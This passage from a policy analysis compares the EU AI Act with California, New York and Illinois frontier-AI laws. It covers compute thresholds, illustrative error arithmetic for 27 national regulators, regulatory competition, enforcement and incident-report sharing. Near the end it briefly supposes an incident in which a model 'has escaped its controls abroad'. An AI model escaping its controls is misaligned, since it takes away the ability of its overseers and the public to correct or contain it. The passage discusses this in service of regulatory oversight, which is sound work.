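California and New York count the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's training total, so if the company used another 6×10²⁵ operations to improve the model, the total would reach 1.1×10²⁶ and both laws would apply.

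CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that in May 2026 about fifteen models fell into this gap, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and only three were above it. By that count, the EU's strictest duties would apply to about six times as many models as the American laws. The true ratio is uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret, and the newest models are probably larger than the ones on the list.

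Compute is also a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. The Commission can designate a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition once a year, while New York's regulators can write more detailed rules themselves, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Thresholds that match today could therefore diverge again as each regulator updates its own.

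### How 27 decisions can multiply errors

Identical thresholds would still leave the problem of judgement. Suppose that each of the EU's 27 member states had to clear a model before release, that all of them applied the same rules, and that every authority was good at its job. When an authority examines a dangerous model, it wrongly clears it 5 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the others'. If one clearance opens the whole EU market, the developer needs only one mistake:

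chance of release = 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

A single European authority of the same quality would let the model through 5 percent of the time.

If member states had to accept one another's decisions, as they do for many products, one clearance would legally open the whole market. One clearance could also have that effect in practice if the developer released the model openly, since people in the other 26 countries could download it. If each clearance counted only at home and the company could keep foreign users out, the dangerous model would be on sale in an average of 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 countries.

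Now suppose any authority can block a model for the whole EU. A dangerous model then gets through only if all 27 authorities fail at once, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. But if each authority wrongly blocks a safe model 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is again about 75 percent, so Europeans would lose about three out of four safe models. Some people would accept that loss for models that could cause a catastrophe, but probably not for every new version of a chatbot.

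Neither result requires a careless regulator. The error grows because the most lenient of 27 authorities, or the most cautious, decides for everyone. If three authorities test the model and the majority decides, at least two have to make the same mistake, and the error rate falls well below that of a single authority:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

In practice, the authorities' errors would be correlated, because they would read the same safety report from the developer, run similar tests and watch one another. In 2021 Spain's health minister said that Spain was joining other countries that had chosen a precautionary suspension. Suppose the shared evidence misleads every authority in 4 percent of cases, and each authority makes its own mistake in about 1 percent of the rest. Each is still wrong in about 5 percent of cases overall.

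| How errors arise | Dangerous model released if one clearance out of 27 is enough | Dangerous model released if a majority of three decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 75% | 0.7% |
| Mostly from shared evidence | 28% | 4% |
| Entirely from shared evidence | 5% | 5% |

The middle column also gives the chance that at least one authority blocks a safe model when any of them can. Sharing evidence makes 27 separate decisions much less erratic, because the authorities tend to be right or wrong together. It also removes most of the benefit of asking three authorities instead of one. If all three rely on the developer's own report and the report is wrong, the two extra approvals provide no additional protection.

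These figures are not a forecast, because the 5 percent is invented and the AI Act does not require anyone to approve a general-purpose model before release. They also don't account for strategy: a developer free to choose where to apply would try the authority with the most lenient record first, so one weak authority could matter more than 26 good ones.

### Whether competition lowers standards

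People who fear national control expect governments to compete for developers by weakening their rules. Others expect strict rules to spread, because a company that sells in many markets may find it cheaper to follow the strictest major market's rules everywhere than to run several versions of its product. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" when the strict rules come from the EU.

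The American states are the best available test, since each writes its own law. Part of their record looks like a weakening of standards. This is evidence that companies can weaken a law through lobbying, which they can do at any level of government, but it does not show that the states were trying to undercut one another. CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Legislators in California and New York both removed mandatory outside evaluation from later bills, in New York after fierce opposition.

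After that, the states converged. New York rewrote its law along Californian lines, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a "Sacramento Effect", but kept its shorter reporting deadline. Illinois then copied the template and added an annual independent audit, which suggests it was not competing to be the most lenient state. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI supports building a national standard out of matching state laws and calls this "reverse federalism". Separate governments can evidently produce similar rules when a few large companies want uniformity.

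CSIS doubts that the American rules came from Brussels, arguing that the American and European rules developed together, with many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups involved in both. The compute thresholds go back to President Biden's executive order of 2023. This is encouraging for the consistency of written rules, but the people who help write a safety framework in several capitals do not also run the tests and sign the orders.

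Whether a strict rule spreads probably depends on what it regulates. A company trains a model once, so a duty that changes how it trains or evaluates the model benefits users everywhere. Reporting deadlines may spread too, because a company that has prepared a report for New York within 72 hours has little reason to make California wait the full 15 days. An order to withdraw a model is less likely to spread, because the company can obey it in one country and keep selling the model in others.

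The argument that national control would lower standards is strongest for orders that block a model. A government that blocks a model from its own leading developer loses jobs and tax revenue at home, while much of the safety benefit goes to people abroad. As with Majone's polluters, outsiders would struggle to prove that the government was being lenient. We therefore expect national control to weaken judgements and enforcement more than published rules, though published rules can weaken too, as the Basel standards have in national law.

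The three American laws already differ in their provisions for enforcement. Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety frameworks, whereas Illinois will use auditors. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeated ones. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026, before the state's law had taken effect (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). A developer could face quite different consequences in California and New York under nearly the same text.

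### How many independent checks are worth having

National control would also duplicate work. If each member state employed only ten people to evaluate frontier models, the EU would need 270, more than seven times the 36 in the Commission's enforcement unit before its powers took effect. Governments would compete with AI companies for the same small group of specialists. Each extra team with access to an unreleased model would also increase the risk of its theft.

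Supporters of national control can reply that a second opinion is worth its drawbacks, because a danger missed by a single supervisor goes unnoticed for 450 million people. Political pressure on the Commission could also affect every decision at once. An independent national institute might notice a problem that the Commission had overlooked or preferred not to raise. The vaccine suspensions are a fair example of national authorities taking an early signal seriously.

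This argument supports having several testers but gives little reason to have 27. In the example with independent errors, going from one authority to a majority of three cuts the error rate from 5 percent to 0.7 percent, and going to five cuts it to about 0.1 percent, so the other 22 could remove very little further error. The gain also depends on the testers using different methods and having direct access to the model. A small national office that only read the developer's report would not meet those conditions.

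Different rules can also serve as useful experiments. Nobody yet knows whether outside auditors catch much that a developer's own staff would miss. Illinois will provide some evidence after 2028, and CSIS recommends that Congress learn from the states before replacing their laws. Experimenting works for audits and paperwork, where a failure does little harm, but it works less well for the most dangerous models, because a state that tries lenient rules exposes everyone else to the consequences.

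### What could keep national systems consistent

Common minimum rules are the easiest remedy to agree on. CSIS found four duties in nearly every framework it compared: a developer must write a safety framework, publish it, assess its models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. Governments could adopt these duties as a minimum and still set stricter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative-leaning American think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A common compute threshold would improve consistency even more, because the duties apply only to models the law covers. Even under common minimum rules, however, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same test.

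Mutual recognition can help with that or make it worse, depending on what governments recognise. If they accept one another's clearances, one mistake again opens the whole market. We think it is better for them to accept one another's test results but make their own decisions, which saves most of the cost of duplicated testing and still lets them disagree. They would also inherit any flaw in the original test, so a second team should repeat part of the work with its own methods. This requires at least two institutes capable of the testing.

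The American laws already contain a limited form of recognition. California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting rule as compliance with their own, but only if they decide the federal rule is at least as strict. EU member states could use the same test for one another's incident reports if supervision moved to them.

Sharing incident reports takes less effort than sharing tests and would help even governments that agree on little else. A regulator that learns within days that a model has escaped its controls abroad can look for the same fault at home. Confidentiality is the main obstacle. California's authorities may pass reports to the state's legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", a list that does not include foreign regulators. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

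Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This suits New York, whose AI office is part of its Department of Financial Services. The state's law may also be worded broadly enough to let that office send reports to the Commission, although a court might read it more narrowly. Without such an arrangement, European regulators would depend on what the company chose to tell them, or wait for New York's annual summary, which will omit developers' names and will not appear before 2028.
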